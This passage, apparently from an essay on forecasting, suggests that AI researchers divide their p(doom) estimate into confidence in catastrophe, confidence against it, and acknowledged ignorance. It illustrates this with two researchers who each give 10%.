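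An expert on AI could similarly divide 100% between certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Of two researchers who both have a p(doom) of 10%, one might answer 10%, 90% and 0%, and the other 1%, 9% and 90%. The evidence for and against is in the same proportion in both answers, but the second researcher is admitting that they know very little. A government would learn more from these answers than from two identical figures of 10%. But if the second researcher's original 10% was a gut feeling, the 1% probably will be too.
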